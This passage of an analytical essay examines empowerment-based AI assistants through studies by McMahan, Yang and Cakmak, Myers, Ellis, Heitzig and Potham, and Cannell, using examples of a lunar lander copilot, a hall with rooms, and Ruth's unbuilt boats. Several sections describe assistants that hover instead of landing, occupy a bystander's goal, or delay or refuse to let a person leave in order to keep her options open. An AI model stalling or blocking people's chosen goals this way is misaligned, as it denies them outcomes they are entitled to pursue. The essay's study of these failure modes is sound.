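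McMahan and colleagues trained this copilot on ten million examples of a skilled program's flying, with no information about where that program was trying to land and no bonus for keeping options open. The copilot then adjusted each of the person's commands to look more like the examples. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, an expert program hit about 19 targets a minute on its own and none with the copilot's help. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the copilot couldn't tell precisely where the expert was aiming. It may have smoothed away the movements that would have reached the target.

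An assistant can thus keep someone from finishing simply because it overrides them without knowing where they want to go. Du and colleagues' copilot couldn't see the flags either, so some of its hovering may have had the same cause. But it hovered more as they raised the weight on the bonus, and its not seeing the flags can't explain that increase. When McMahan and colleagues let their copilot intervene only if its action was better for every possible goal, people ran out of time in 0.1% of flights and landed successfully in 91.7%.

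In a newer study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one simulated person's empowerment on small grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 56% of the layouts. Assistants that inferred the person's goal did worse, at 49% to 96%. These grids can't show whether an assistant prevents people from finishing, because a new goal appears each time someone reaches one. In one kind of layout, though, an assistant that maximised empowerment moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there while the bystander kept trying to reach it.

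### Hovering and preparing

Ruth's Saturdays in the shed look a lot like hovering. Both kept a good outcome within reach for as long as possible, and there was always a reason to continue. The assistant's score also leaves out what is lost by waiting, which for Ruth was the boats she could have been building.

But the players in the lander game wanted to land, and a hovering copilot would have stopped them, whereas nobody stopped Ruth. The copilot is more like a guardian who controls a young man's money and keeps refusing to release it for a workshop because the young man might want it for something else. The young man is as ready as ever, and he has reason to complain. Ruth made the decision herself every time, so if her life went worse for it, her own choices are part of the explanation.

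The lander is a mild case in that a player can see the copilot won't let the craft come down. Suppose Ruth had asked an assistant of this kind what to do each spring. It could have pointed out, truthfully, that seasoned oak can become any boat, or be sold, while a half-built dinghy can only become a dinghy. It wouldn't have needed to override her, because she would probably have agreed. None of these experiments tested an assistant that only gives advice, so they don't show how strongly such advice would affect people.

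There is also less reason to hover in a life than in a game. The lander's *episode*, meaning one run of the task from start to the state that ends it, finishes when it touches the ground, but Ruth could have launched a boat in June and started another in July. Suppose that in the hall example each room led back to the hall after one step. If the woman left at the first step, then went back and stayed in the hall, the assistant would score 18 bits instead of 20, losing only the 2 bits it missed while she was in the room. Finishing a task might even increase a person's influence. Nell's first boat probably brought her customers, and each new customer gave her new choices.

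How strongly an assistant that protects a person's options penalizes finishing a task depends on how much of what comes afterwards its designers include. If they include nothing after the project ends, the assistant treats finishing it like the person's death, because it counts no options beyond that point. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to leave the important decisions to the programmer. The episode does end when the program is finished, but only the programmer can end it.

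Some choices permanently narrow a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. They say they wouldn't want an assistant to stand in the way. Whether it would do so depends on what its model of the world includes. If the model includes only where the family can travel, having a child counts as a loss of many bits. If it also includes everything the parents can do with a child that they couldn't do without one, having a child might count as a gain, though few parents would settle the question by counting options.

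## Can an assistant protect options and still let people finish?

An assistant that counts only what a person could do ignores whether she ever does any of it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues count only the influence she uses, which they call *effective empowerment*. They measure it as the mutual information between her next action and a state some way into the future, based on her and the assistant's actual behavior. The woman who presses the same one of her four buttons every day still has 2 bits of empowerment, but her effective empowerment is zero.

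### When influence brings reward

Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment says something about how well people do. Let E be a person's effective empowerment, J the average reward she gets across all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. If β happens to equal e and E is 0.25, for example, her average reward is at least 0.5.

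The proof starts from the idea that, in the very distant future, where she ends up no longer depends on where she is now. We can then learn about that future from her present action only by learning her goals. If her actions reveal a lot about her goals, some actions must serve those goals better than others, so she must be getting some reward by choosing them.

This is a guaranteed minimum, so raising E raises the minimum but not necessarily the reward. It is also an average over goals, and the proof assumes that she is equally likely to want any state. That assumption matters for the board of switches that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described, which gave a person plenty to do while the assistant blocked everything she wanted. Someone who can't reach any of her goals has no reason to prefer one switch to another. If she flips them at random, her choice among eight actions can give her up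 to 3 bits of effective empowerment at each step. The theorem allows this because it treats every pattern of switches as something she might want.

Finishing conflicts with a different assumption, that every state stays reachable. In the hall with four exits, a woman who enters a room can never leave it. The formula for the assumption requires only that she could reach every state from where she started, and she could. But the proof works only if the distant future doesn't depend on where she is now, and once she enters room B, she stays there forever.

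Myers and colleagues point out that the assumption holds automatically if a task keeps restarting and could restart in any state. So the guarantee fits a cook who serves one dish after another, as their simulated cook did, much better than a woman launching the only boat she will have time to build. In the kitchen with the narrow passage, the cook scored 91 points with their assistant, much more than with one that moved at random, and only 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. They didn't test the assistant with real people.

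### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Another fix is to let only the person end the task. In Ellis and colleagues' setup, a coding assistant suggests text, and the programmer can accept it and write more, reject it and write something else, or declare the program finished.

The assistant learns from existing programs. A language model is given the start of a program, but not the problem it should solve, and estimates how likely each next piece of text is. The assistant learns to keep writing as long as the probability of the whole continuation stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces are each 95% likely, it writes all four, because 0.95 to the fourth power is 0.81. If the fifth piece is 90% likely, adding it would lower the total to 0.73, so the assistant stops and leaves the choice to the programmer.

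The idea is that typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the program. But some choices are hard to predict and make almost no difference, such as whether to call a variable "total" or "result". An important choice can also be predictable. Ruth turned her timber every Saturday for thirty years, so an assistant that learned from her diary would treat turning it again as routine and fill it in for her.

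Unlike the lander copilot, this assistant has no incentive to prolong a task, because Ellis and colleagues train it to reproduce single stretches of text and don't reward it when the program takes longer to write.

Eighteen people tested the assistant, each working on one of two Python problems. Each person spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the new assistant, and the other was the same language model without the training and could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

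Fourteen of the eighteen said they would rather use the new assistant. If people had no preference, a result this strong would happen about once in 65 such studies. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, though that could easily be chance. It made fewer suggestions, 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 13.

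This is fairly good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time. It is weaker evidence that such an assistant helps them finish, because Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not how many solved the problem. To measure that, they used language models to simulate programmers on 554 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the best result from any other version of the same assistant for comparison.

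| Simulated programmer | Assistant's model | Stops at decisions | Best other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The new assistant did best in every comparison, though its lead in the first row is within the margin of error. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. But their own figures average about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other, and only one pairing comes close to 192%. The improvement is still large, but a competition problem has a clear end, since the program either passes the tests or doesn't, and the simulated programmers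 had no particular reason to put off finishing.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham change what the assistant counts. For them, a goal is a set of states in which a person has what she wants. Her *capability* for a goal, C, is

- 1 if the present state already satisfies the goal,
- 0 if the task has ended without satisfying it,
- otherwise γ times the average value of C in the next state.

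The average takes in how she would act if she had that goal, how other people behave, and what the assistant will actually do. γ is a little below 1, because a goal can stop mattering while she waits. So C is roughly her chance of reaching the goal, with a deduction for delay. Her *individual power*, in bits, combines all n goals she might have:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + ... + Cₙ²)

Heitzig and Potham allow any exponent above 1 but think 2 is the natural choice. Squaring favors reliability, so two goals that a person can reach for certain give her 1 bit, while four goals that she can reach half the time give her 0 bits.

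Suppose γ is 0.99 and the woman is in the hall again. She has five possible goals, one for each room and one for being in the hall, because Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some goal. If the assistant lets her leave now, her power is log₂(1 + 4 × 0.99²), or 2.3 bits. If it will never let her leave, her capability for every room is zero and her power is log₂ 1, or zero, because the measure doesn't count choices the assistant will never allow.

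More options don't always give her more power on this measure, because people make mistakes when choosing from a long menu. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about e^β − 1 when the exponent is 2, which gives 19 when β is 3.

The measure can also reflect obstacles that come from a person's own habits. Suppose one of Ruth's possible goals is to have started a boat. If she would start next Saturday, her capability is 0.99. If she would put it off 999 Saturdays out of 1,000, her capability is about 0.09, although nobody is stopping her. In that case, an assistant could raise her power by finding her a customer with a deposit. This depends on an accurate model of how Ruth behaves, which Heitzig and Potham assume the assistant already has.

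The score also depends on which goals are on the list. If the list leaves out the positions of the switches, the board of switches no longer raises the score of an assistant that blocks everything a person wants. But Heitzig and Potham admit that some goals come in many more variations than others, which could distort the score. They consider treating every possible state as a goal instead, though the switch positions would then count again.

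### Asking twice

Refusing for ever scores badly, but asking for confirmation can score well. Heitzig and Potham imagine a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B and says the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant acts only after she has stated the same choice a certain number of times in a row. If she contradicts herself, she starts again. With γ at 0.99, her capability for whichever she wants is:

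| Times she must state her choice | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |
| The assistant never acts | 0 |

If the assistant acts on a single order, it does the wrong thing one time in ten. If she must confirm the order, a mistake gets through only when she makes it twice in a row, which happens in 1% of attempts. A third statement would catch most of the remaining errors, but the extra delay outweighs that benefit, so the assistant asks her to confirm once and then obeys. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier account, gives two confirmations for the same error rate, but the later formula gives one.

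The earlier paper also includes a small experiment. A simulated person is behind a locked door, and a robot that doesn't know where the person wants to go learns to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the experiment is no harder a test of whether an assistant lets people finish than Du and colleagues' grid was.

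### Will it obey in the end?

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant will eventually obey, because otherwise the person wouldn't have had the capability in the first place. In the example with A and B, though, it obeys because it committed to doing so at the start. It also cares only about how much power the person has at that point, not later. The prediction is less secure without these two conditions.

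Without a commitment, the assistant chooses each action by how much power people will have in the states that follow. Suppose the woman in the hall asks to leave at the last possible moment. Whether she ends up in the room or stays in the hall, she will have nothing left to choose. Her power is zero either way, so the assistant has no reason to let her go. The expectation that it would let her go raised her power earlier, and refusing now doesn't change that. The man in Purgatory had a similar need to bind himself. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would make binding commitments if it could, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

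A commitment doesn't settle when the assistant will obey. If the assistant cares about later moments, it tries to minimize the sum of a penalty, 2^(−I), over those moments, where I is her power in bits. The penalty is 1 when she has no power and a quarter when she has 2 bits. Suppose the task lasts ten moments, each counts 99% as much as the one before, and the other adjustable settings are all 1.

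| What the assistant commits to | Her power at the start | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Letting her leave at once | 2.3 bits | 8.8 |
| Letting her leave at the last chance | 2.1 bits | 2.8 |
| Never letting her leave | 0 bits | 9.6 |

The assistant would promise to let her out and keep her waiting for as long as possible. If it cared only about her power at the start, it would let her out at once. Heitzig and Potham mention the incentive to delay, noting that putting off an irreversible action leaves a person with the power to decide for longer. If the rooms offered choices of their own, she would lose much less by leaving early. But some things people want to finish don't lead to anything else.

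### Only the moments count

Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom they call "momentism", that the value of a course of events depends only on how much power people have at each moment. They don't discuss Velleman, but this closely resembles a view of well-being he rejects, that how well off someone was at each moment, listed in order, could determine how good their life was.

The rule favors steady power over uneven power with the same total, so two moments at 2 bits have a penalty of 0.5, while one at 1 bit and one at 3 bits have a penalty of about 0.62. Under another axiom, it is better to have more power earlier, so a person whose options dwindle does slightly better than one whose options grow, if the amounts are the same. Still, anyone who has the numbers in order can apply the rule without knowing what happened. If Velleman's two politicians had the same power at every moment, the rule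 would give the same value to winning the election and winning the lottery.

That isn't necessarily a fault in an assistant. To improve someone's life story, it would have to judge which ending suited her, and she might reasonably want to decide that herself. But it also means the rule gives no weight to what a person has already put into something. Suppose a woman has worked on a dictionary for twenty years and could finish it in one more, and could also learn to sail in a year. If an assistant had to close off one of these options, the rule would give it no reason to prefer either. The twenty years would count only because they have brought the dictionary within a year of completion.

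Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over time, giving each person a figure for "individual lifetime power", and then combines these figures across people. They prefer to combine across people first, mostly for practical reasons. The lifetime figure would still depend only on the sequence of moments.

### Spending options

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI could help people get more wealth, health, knowledge and influence. Because these are useful for almost any long-term goal, he argues, the AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

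His readers objected that such an AI would want people to collect resources and never spend them. One worried that it would try to change people until they wanted nothing except power. Cannell replied that an AI would have to preserve a person's identity for her empowerment to mean anything, but he largely conceded the point about spending. If someone pays $100 for a good meal, she gives up some options for pleasure, and an AI devoted only to her empowerment would always prefer her to keep the money. He thinks such trades are rarer than they look, since dinner with friends turns money into friendship and a submarine trip gives the passenger a story to tell. It is harder to find a similar gain in a meal eaten alone at home.

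Cannell suggests making the AI only as patient as the person it serves, or having it use what it has learned about human values for short-term choices and empowerment for long-term ones. The reader who brought up the submarine thought it would be hard to decide how far ahead the AI should look. If it looks only a short way ahead, it will neglect long-term consequences, and if it looks very far ahead, it will never let anyone spend anything.

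Cannell also thinks the lander copilot hovered only because the game was so short. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years to live after landing, landing would keep more options open than hovering. He is probably right about most things people finish, but his argument helps less with the last things they do. A woman of eighty who wants to finish a boat can't expect it to give her many new options.

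Cannell answers that a successful AI would probably free people from ageing and death, and that people with unlimited time would care more about the long run. But this makes the problem worse, because his claim that empowerment agrees with people's own goals is strongest for someone who hardly discounts the future. Like the drinker whose bottle of wine always improves, that person always has a reason to wait another day.

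### Learning what someone wants

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts without knowing a person's goals and gradually learns them. Her power would then depend on the average of C², weighted by how likely she is to have each goal. The faster the assistant learned, the more it would behave like one that infers a goal and pursues it.

Squaring the chance of success is supposed to make the assistant value reliability, but it can also make the assistant too willing to bet on a guess about which room she wants. Suppose all four doors in the hall stick, so that each opens nine times in ten. The assistant can leave them alone, or it can repair door B completely but jam the others. Ignoring delay, leaving them alone scores 0.9², or 0.81, and repairing door B scores the probability that she wants room B. If the assistant is 85% sure that she does, it will repair the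 door, and her chance of getting where she wants will fall from 90% to 85%.

The assistant may also be overconfident in its guess, as happened when Du and colleagues gave an assistant only wrong goals to choose from. Myers and colleagues avoid inferring rewards partly because an assistant that is even slightly wrong about what someone wants can do serious harm.

An assistant could ask instead of guessing, as in the example with A and B. That works well for a person who knows what she wants and only sometimes misstates it. Ruth's case would have been harder. Her thirty years of Saturdays in the shed could mean that she wanted to build boats and kept putting it off, or that she preferred the shed. If an assistant had asked her in any of those springs whether she wanted to start, she would probably have said yes, next year.
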